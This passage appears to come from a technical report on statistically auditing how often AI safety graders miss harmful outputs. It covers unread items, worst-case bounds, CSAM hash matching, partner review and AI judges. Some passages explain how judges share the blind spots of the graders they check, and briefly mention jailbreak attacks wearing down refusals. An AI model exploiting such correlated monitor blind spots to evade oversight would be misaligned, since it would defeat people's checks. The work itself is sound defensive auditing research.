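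If all 60 unread items are harmful, the formula gives 0.98 × 0.102% + 0.02 × 100%, or 2.1%. The table shows 2.5% because the unread share is an estimate too, and another random sample might have contained 50 or 70 unread items. The table's figure is the usual 95% bound for 60 misses in 3,000, which allows for this. The same uncertainty adds at most about 0.05 percentage points to the middle row.

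The middle row is a reasonable compromise only if the auditor has good evidence for "one in ten". That evidence could come from a cleared expert who later read some of the withheld items, or from a second reader who labelled a batch that others had skipped. Without such evidence, the auditor has made up a number that accounts for two-thirds of the bound.

### Worst-case bounds

Counting every unread item as harmful gives the upper end of what Manski calls a worst-case bound, and counting them all as harmless gives the lower end. The true rate must lie between the two, whatever the reason items went unread, and the range is as wide as the unread share. In the invented audit, it runs from 0% to 2% before allowing for chance.

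A larger sample does not narrow this range. Suppose the auditor draws 30,000 outputs and 600 go unread. If the other 29,400 contain no misses, the bound for read items falls to about 0.01%, but the worst case for all outputs is still slightly above 2%. The company could spend ten times as much on reading and learn almost nothing more about that worst case, so it would do better to find readers for some of the 60 unread outputs in the original sample.

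Other kinds of auditor assume the worst about sampled items that go unchecked. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) requires accountants who check a sample of a company's transactions to treat a selected item as an error if they can't check it, for example because the company has lost the documents, and no suitable alternative check exists. Relativity's *Review validation statistics* describes a similar rule in software for legal reviewers. The software counts each skipped document in an elusion test as relevant, which raises the elusion rate.

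An AI auditor can count the unread items in a sample as misses without knowing how many unreadable outputs the whole pool contains. A similar rule has been proposed for election audits, which compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. When a sampled ballot can't be found, *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) proposes treating it as whatever ballot would most undermine the announced result. The paper proves that this keeps the risk of confirming a wrong winner below the audit's limit. Auditors need to do this only for ballots that they draw and can't find, and don't have to know how many others are missing. *MERGE* (2024) applies the rule to ballots that the post delays or loses.

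The main objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a version for surveys in the 1950s and later played it down for this reason. The objection applies especially to elusion tests, where the claimed rates are so low that counting even one unread item as a miss noticeably weakens the bound.

Manski replies that a wide bound accurately reflects what the data can support. Stronger assumptions narrow the bound but make the result less credible, a trade-off he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". An auditor can address both arguments by publishing the worst-case bound first and then showing how much each added assumption narrows it.

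The same approach works for outputs that someone reads but can't confidently label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends marking ambiguous texts and reporting the range of results across every defensible way to classify them. If readers can't agree on five outputs, the auditor can calculate the bound once counting all five as misses and once counting none.

### Using the reasons to narrow the bound

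Records of why each item went unread can make the worst case less extreme. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, developed a method for doing this with an HIV survey in rural Malawi. Some people were missing because they had refused the test or were in hospital, which was probably related to their HIV status, but others had moved away, which probably was not. They applied the worst case only to the first group and assumed that the second resembled the population as a whole. This more than halved the width of the bounds.

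Suppose that in the invented audit a server fault lost 40 of the 60 unread items, and the other 20 went unread for reasons connected with their content or language. The auditor sets the 40 aside and counts the 20 as misses:

20 ÷ (3,000 − 40) = 0.68%

With the usual allowance for chance, the upper bound is about 1%, compared with 2.5% when all 60 count as misses.

The bound depends on whether the server fault was random. If the fault mainly affected very long conversations, and jailbreaks tend to be long, the 40 lost items may contain more harm than average. Jiang and Ding suggest moving reasons from one group to the other and recalculating the bounds each time. If the auditor no longer trusts the explanation for the server fault, the bound goes back to 2.5%.

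### Tipping-point analysis

In a tipping-point analysis, the auditor starts with the conclusion and works out how harmful the unread items would have to be to overturn it. Medical researchers use the method when patients drop out of a trial. In two Alzheimer's trials described in *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease*, the analysis makes the estimated results for missing patients steadily worse until the trial's conclusion changes.

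The method's appeal, according to *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, is that researchers can answer the question without knowing why the data are missing. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* obtains the tipping point by setting a bound equal to the critical value and solving for the unknown. For an elusion test, the critical value is the rate that the company wants to claim:

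(1 − *m*) × bound for read items + *m* × tipping point = claimed rate

In the invented audit, the first term is 0.98 × 0.102%, or 0.1%. If the company claims an elusion rate below 0.5%, the tipping point is (0.5% − 0.1%) ÷ 0.02, or 20%. The claim fails if 12 or more of the 60 unread items are harmful.

| Claimed elusion rate | Tipping point | Harmful items among the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
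| Below 1 in 500 | 5% | 3 |
| Below 1 in 200 | 20% | 12 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 45% | 27 |

If a company planned a sample of 3,000 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000, a single harmful item among the unread ones would overturn that claim. The claim of 1 in 100 is much safer, because nearly half of the unread items would have to be harmful to overturn it.

Someone still has to judge whether the tipping point is plausible, and the reasons items went unread also help with that. If the 40 items lost to the server fault are no worse than the rest, almost all of the 12 harmful items would have to be among the other 20. A 60% rate of harm would be surprising if most of those 20 were everyday conversations in Icelandic, but not if they were images that a CSAM filter had removed.

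### Replacing unread items

The obvious way to deal with an unread item is to replace it with a newly drawn one. In the invented audit, the auditor would draw 60 replacements, find one or two of them unreadable, and replace those too. The audit would end with 3,000 clean readings, a bound of 0.10% and no unread items.

That bound is correct for outputs that people are able and willing to read. It does not apply to everything the grader passed, because about 2% of those outputs are of a kind that would go unread, and the replacements include none of them. If one in ten of these outputs is harmful, the bound for the whole pool is still about 0.3%, but the auditor has removed the evidence needed to calculate it.

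The Irish accounting standard allows a replacement only when the check doesn't apply to the selected item. Its example is a properly cancelled cheque, for which nobody needed to authorise payment. In an elusion test, the equivalent might be a blank output or a test message from the company's own staff. An output that no reader was cleared to see does not qualify for replacement.

Deleting skipped items from the pool has a similar effect. *EviSafe* (2026), a safety dataset of images and text, had people check 64 records that had quality problems. The reviewers skipped 19, and *EviSafe* removed those from both the final labelled set and the full candidate pool. This was reasonable because the skipped records were low quality and the aim was to build a clean dataset. But an auditor who did the same could no longer tell how much of the original pool had gone unread.

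An auditor can draw extra items to get more readings, provided that the unread items stay in the count. An audit that needed 3,061 draws to obtain 3,000 readings should report 3,061 items drawn and 61 unread.

### Excluded categories

Auditors sometimes leave out a whole category before they draw the sample. A company may audit only text, or only English, because it has no lawful or practical way to review the rest. The formula still applies but isn't much help. If images made up 5% of a product's outputs, the worst-case bound for the whole product would be above 5%, however well the text audit went.

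It is clearer to say that the audit covers only text and provides no estimate for images. Under the Irish accounting standard, auditors can likewise project a subgroup's results only to the items in that subgroup. An elusion rate for English text therefore doesn't apply to the whole product, even if most of the product's output is English text.

Some developers disclose their exclusions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that regulation constrained its child-safety tests, so the company tested only text-based harms that red teamers may lawfully probe. It also calls the result a "comprehensive review of the model", which a hurried reader could take to cover more than those tests.

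*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) covers single text prompts in 11 of 12 hazard categories, and leaves out images and longer conversations. The researchers ran twelve types of attack but left one out of the results because their automated evaluator couldn't handle it properly. They also report that the human labels used to calibrate the evaluator contain no examples of two attacks added later, so nobody has directly checked its accuracy on those two.

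A category can also disappear after sampling. Zhou and colleagues sampled 45 requests involving copyright, and their automatic checks removed all of them. Their table gives the number of requests in each category at each stage, so readers can see that the results don't cover copyright. An auditor who drops a category only after finding it hard to read should count its items as unread, because otherwise auditors could relabel any difficult group of outputs as an exclusion partway through the audit.

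### Readers who stay in the job

Turnover among readers could distort the labels of items that people do read. Surveys suggest that moderators who are more distressed are more likely to leave. If those who stay are less shocked by harmful material, they may label fewer borderline outputs as harmful, which would lower the measured elusion rate even though the grader hasn't changed.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 American internet users to rate online comments. The odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others targeted by toxic content as for people who did not. At that ratio, if half of the other raters called a comment toxic, about 44% of this group would. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these people may have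 become desensitised. However, people who had been harassed themselves were more likely to call a comment toxic.

These participants were not professional reviewers, and the survey did not follow them over time. Park and colleagues note that repeated exposure may numb moderators or make them more sensitive. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that when police analysts classify abuse images, seeing the rest of a suspect's collection can affect how they judge later images, and calls for more research. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that experienced analysts disagree significantly about a child's age and the severity of an image.

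The evidence is too weak to justify adjusting an elusion rate up or down. An auditor can test for the problem by giving new and experienced readers some of the same outputs and comparing their labels. Recording who skips which items also helps, because as the most sensitive readers leave, a team may skip fewer items while its labels become more lenient.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report should give the number of items drawn, read and unread, and break down the unread ones by reason and category. For the invented audit, the breakdown might look like this:

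| Category | Drawn | Read | Possibly illegal | No cleared expert | Skipped | Unknown language | Server fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content and abuse | 120 | 108 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Weapons | 60 | 54 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 2,820 | 2,778 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 37 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,940 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 40 |

Only 2% of the whole sample went unread, but the share was 10% for both sexual content and weapons, compared with 1.5% for everything else. The result for weapons is also much weaker than the result for the whole sample. If the auditor ignores the six unread weapons items, the 54 clean readings still only give an upper bound of about 5% on the elusion rate for weapons. If all six count as misses, the upper bound is about 19%.

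Filling in such a table requires the software to record a reason whenever someone skips or withholds an item. The form in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study in which people rated AI-generated images, gave raters who chose "unsure" a list of reasons to select from. A similar question after each skip would take a few seconds. The auditor also needs to sort unread items into categories, usually with an automated topic label, and should disclose when those labels are used.

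The report should list separately any category that the auditor excluded before the draw, with its approximate share of all outputs. It should also state how many replacements the auditor drew and why. It should give the bound twice, once with the unread items left out and once with all of them counted as misses. A company can publish all of this without revealing hazardous content. Some counts may be sensitive, for example because they would show that a model often produces weapons material that only experts with security clearance can judge. In that case, the company can combine the counts for two reasons and still publish the total.

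## Substitutes for direct reading

When an auditor cannot read part of a sample, software can compare images with a database of known abuse material, or an authorised organisation can do the reading. Developers can also test a model on lawful content that resembles unlawful content, or have an AI judge label the outputs. Only the authorised organisation produces gold labels, and it works slowly.

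### Matching against known abuse images

Hash matching turns each image into a short code, called a hash, and checks that code against a list made from images that people have already confirmed as CSAM. A company needs only the list, so its staff don't have to hold or view the originals. Thorn (2025) recommends the method to AI developers for cleaning their training data. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, by the video-generator company Runway, lists it among the tools the company uses for that purpose.

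In an audit, the software could check every image the grader had passed rather than only a sample. A match is very strong evidence of CSAM and would probably give the company the actual knowledge that triggers its duty to report.

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. Other kinds give similar codes to similar-looking images, so they can also find resized or lightly edited copies. Neither kind recognises a newly generated image, because it isn't a copy of anything on the list. An image generator could therefore produce a million outputs without a match and still have a high elusion rate for CSAM. Hash matching is more useful for a chatbot that accepts uploads, since users may upload images that are already on the list.

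For unfamiliar images, Thorn recommends software that predicts whether an image is CSAM and flags it for manual review. This software is another grader that also misses some CSAM, and it is hard to build and test. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that most organisations have no access to CSAM and that no public benchmark exists for comparing detection tools.

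### Review by an authorised partner

An organisation with legal permission to view abuse images can supply the missing labels. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity, already assesses AI-generated material. The IWF says it recorded 426 reports of such material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. Its analysts grade severity and put 3,086 items in the most serious category. This grading is close to the judgement an auditor needs, and the IWF is a candidate for authorised testing under the new British defence.

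In the United States, NCMEC could lawfully do this, but its main role is to receive reports. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from the Technology Coalition, an industry group, describes a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC. The template lets a company explain that an image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which helps NCMEC and the police sort their reports. An audit instead requires someone who can lawfully study the images to report back to the company on what its grader missed.

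Thorn's engineers have to wait for partners' feedback when a detection model performs badly. One of them, David Rust-Smith, told Mithani that this arrangement "limits the velocity" of the work and makes Thorn depend on strong relationships with its partners. Developers normally change a grader, look at its errors and try again, often within a day. If each round took a partner two weeks, ten rounds would take almost five months.

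The developer's findings also depend on which material the partner reviews. A partner could run the grader on its own collection of abuse images and report how many the grader missed. That miss rate applies only to the collection, which may consist mainly of photographs of real abuse and look quite different from a generator's outputs. To estimate the elusion rate, the partner would have to review a random sample of the outputs the grader had passed. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and the partner's analysts have more urgent work.

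Reviewing only the suspicious images would take the partner much less time, but an American company that sent them could be distributing CSAM unless they were part of a report to NCMEC. Thorn's *Safety by design one year of progress* calls for structured partnerships between companies and public bodies so that outside testing can be lawful.

### Testing the lawful components

Developers can test whether a model can produce the lawful components of an illegal image instead of generating the image itself. Thorn reasons, as Mithani reports, that a model that can make an image of a child and an image of a nude adult can also make a sexual image of a child. A tester can request the two lawful images separately and never combine them. The test is quick and exposes nobody to abuse material.

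Removing one component from a model's training data may not make the model safe, although the same reasoning suggests it could. In 2025, Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University described a preliminary result to Mithani. Her team had filtered out about 94% of the training images for one concept, such as children, but the model could still produce a combined image, a child wearing glasses.

In the published version, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 automated ways to find children in image datasets. The best one found 93.9% of the child images in a labelled test set, but also flagged 35% of the images without children. They then trained image generators from scratch on two datasets, with and without filtering. In the smaller dataset, which had 2.3 million images, at least 9,800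 images of children probably remained after filtering.

The researchers asked the models for children wearing glasses, as a lawful stand-in for CSAM, and had people judge the results. They measured difficulty by the number of prompts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each prompt succeeds with probability *r*, that is the smallest *n* for which

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.95

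The filtered model trained on the smaller dataset needed 12 prompts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per prompt under the rule of three's formula. The filtered model trained on the larger dataset needed nine. After 16 minutes of retraining on 1,000 images of children, the filtered models needed at most one more prompt than the unfiltered models.

Filtering made the children in the models' images look older, about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models. But a developer that has filtered out most images of children can't assume that its model is unable to produce them.

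The paper also contains a counterexample to Thorn's reasoning. The researchers trained an existing image model to draw a cartoon character that was new to it, under a made-up name. The model could draw the character in a forest, but couldn't reliably draw it wearing glasses until the researchers also retrained the part of the model that interprets prompts. A model can therefore learn two concepts and still fail to combine them reliably. Thorn's assumption is still the safer one for a developer to make.

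Nobody can easily check how well results about glasses carry over to CSAM, because a direct comparison would require generating CSAM. The test images mostly show faces and clothed people, while abuse images may show neither. In an interview with Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Creţu says researchers need better proxies. Kale and colleagues suggest auditing models without images, for instance by examining their internal workings, but say nobody has yet tried this for CSAM.

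The bigger problem for an elusion test is that a component test examines the model, not the grader. It can show that a generator is probably able to make CSAM, but not how many such images the grader has passed. Likewise in biology, RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes a test in which RAND asked models to explain common laboratory techniques relevant to biological threats. This test measures the model's knowledge, not its safeguards. Artificial prompts, like those Anthropic wrote for its nuclear grader, do test a grader, but not on real conversations.

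The industry nevertheless recommends lawful proxies. The Technology Coalition advises companies to test content and scenarios they can legally examine, to have child-safety and legal experts decide which risks need a proxy, and to have a procedure ready in case a test unexpectedly produces an illegal image. It acknowledges that legal constraints "limit what testing can reveal". *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists the lack of standard test data and the legal ambiguity around images and video among the remaining obstacles.

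### AI judges in place of expert readers

An AI judge can label every output the grader passed, without the distress or fatigue that human reviewers can experience. People see the material only when they check the judge's flags, whereas blurred review still requires a person to look at it. The legal risk is low for text. For images, the risk depends partly on where the judge runs, because a company that sends suspected CSAM to another company's model may be distributing it.

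AI judges vary widely in how closely they match experts on hazardous content. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations in which an automated attacker tried to wear down a model's refusals, and 50 answers to technical questions. The experts agreed closely with one another, at 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the same measure, the AI judge's agreement with the experts' average was only 0.51 for both.

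The judge ranked the items in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but its scores were far from the experts'. On a 100-point scale, it rated the models' resistance to the attacker 23.8 points higher than the experts did, with the largest gap for the conversations they considered most unsafe. It also rated the technical answers 18.4 points more dangerous. Because the judge was too lenient on one task and too strict on the other, no single adjustment would fix both.

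Jin and colleagues use their judge only to rank models, which is reasonable given these results. An elusion test needs more than a ranking because the auditor has to count the harmful outputs. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and a current model might score more like an expert.

Model judges look better in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), which compared two of them with human experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.71 on how ready-to-use a response was and 0.69 on how much it improved on a web search. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on both.

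The percentage of outputs on which an automated judge agrees with people can hide a high miss rate, because it also counts the harmless outputs that the judge labelled correctly. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and the judge misses 30 of them but raises no false alarms, it agrees with people 97% of the time. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automated evaluator against human labels and broke down its error rates by type of harm and by model, which is more useful to an auditor than a single figure.

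The choice of human comparison group also matters. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of setting up a judge on four collections of expert-graded answers, including two in biology and one on jailbreaks. The simplest, giving the judge a single scoring guide, worked best. In a small pilot, it did at least as well as human graders without expert training, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That is a good reason to prefer a judge to untrained readers, but it doesn't show that a judge can reliably assess weapons content, because untrained readers can't. Dev and colleagues advise checking judges against domain experts before using them.

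### Errors shared with the grader

Even a judge that does well against experts may do badly on the outputs that matter in an elusion test, the harmful ones the grader missed. Suppose a grader passes 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and the auditor's judge catches 80% of harmful outputs in general with no false alarms. If the judge's errors were independent of the grader's, it would flag about 80 of the 100.

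Now suppose the judge shares many of the grader's blind spots and flags only 20. It agrees with the grader on 9,980 of the 10,000 outputs, or 99.8%, which looks reassuring. An auditor who knows about the 80% catch rate might divide 20 by 0.8 and estimate 25 misses, a quarter of the true number. The auditor needs the judge's catch rate on the grader's misses, and can't measure it without people who find some of those misses independently.

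AI judges that work differently still often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return only probabilities, without explanations. When a decision model called Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The material included chemistry answers, health advice and essays, so the figure may differ for hazardous content.

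The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors are also more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. A company that checks its grader with its own best model may therefore be using one of the models least likely to find what the grader missed.

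An unrelated, weaker judge can help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. On safety data the gain was smaller, from 2.0 to 3.1. The small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so people would have to check many false alarms.

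### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many machine labels with a smaller number of human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a version for AI judges:

corrected rate = share flagged by the judge − average of (judge's label − human label)

Each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The judge labels many outputs, and people label a smaller set that the judge has also labelled. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that this smaller set is typically a random sample.

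Suppose the judge flags 300 of 100,000 passed outputs, or 0.3%. People read a random 3,000 of them and find six harmful ones, while the judge flagged nine of the same 3,000. The judge overcounted by three in 3,000, or 0.1 percentage points, so the corrected elusion rate is 0.2%. This correction works on average even if the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge makes the result less precise.

When harm is rare, a judge has to be extremely accurate to save much reading. If the elusion rate is 1 in 1,000 and a judge catches 80% of the missed harmful outputs but wrongly flags 1 in 200 harmless ones, it will raise about six false alarms for every real catch. The corrected estimate will then have about five times the variance of one based on the human sample alone.

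A refined version of the method avoids this by giving an unhelpful judge less weight, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains. The table shows roughly how many human readings it would need to match the precision of 3,000 readings without a judge, if the judge had labelled a very large number of outputs.

| Judge's false alarms | Human readings needed |
|---|---|
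| No judge | 3,000 |
| 1 in 200 | About 2,670 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 870 |

The last figure is optimistic, because 870 readings would contain about one harmful output on average, and the method's usual formulas are unreliable with so little data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites research in which the method did poorly with very few human labels, and sets a minimum of 15 labels for its own software. That may be enough for an ordinary benchmark, but in an elusion test, 15 readings without a miss could not rule out an elusion rate of 18%.

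The human labels also have to come from the category the auditor wants to measure. Suppose a judge misses a tenth of the harmful outputs about cyberattacks but a third of those about biology. If it correctly flagged 100 harmful biology outputs, a correction based on the cyberattack labels would estimate that it missed about 11 more, when it actually missed about 50. Agreement between judges varies with what they are assessing. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that one judge's average agreement with the others was only 0.07, close to chance, when they assessed a response's warnings.

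If nobody may read any outputs in a category, the auditor can't calculate the correction. The share of outputs the judge flagged isn't enough to determine both the judge's error and the true rate. Labelling another million outputs by machine would not help. The auditor would have to assume that the judge is right, or that it errs as it does elsewhere, and couldn't test either assumption. A similar problem arises if readers skip only the worst outputs, because the correction is then based on the easier ones.

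An American company is in a slightly better position with CSAM images. The first review of a random sample is fairly safe, so the company can calculate the correction once. But it can't safely keep the illegal images as a test set, so people must review a new sample for each new version of the judge.

### Choosing a substitute

A corrected AI judge works best for weapons-related text, because experts can usually read a small sample lawfully and the judge can help them assess more text in the same time. For newly generated CSAM images, partner review is better despite the delay, because hash matching can't detect them and component tests don't measure how many there are.

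| Substitute | Legal exposure | Human exposure | Speed | What is left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Low, though a match probably triggers a report | Very little | Fast enough for every output | Newly generated material |
| Authorised partner | Low for the partner, but sending it images may be a crime | Falls on the partner's staff | Slow | Outputs that the partner never receives |
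| Component test | Low | Very little | Fast | How many harmful outputs the grader passes |
| AI judge alone | Low for text, higher for images | Only for people who check its flags | Fast enough for every output | Misses that the judge shares with the grader |
| AI judge with human correction | Same as direct reading | Same as direct reading, for a sample that may be smaller | Limited by the human readers | Categories with no human labels |
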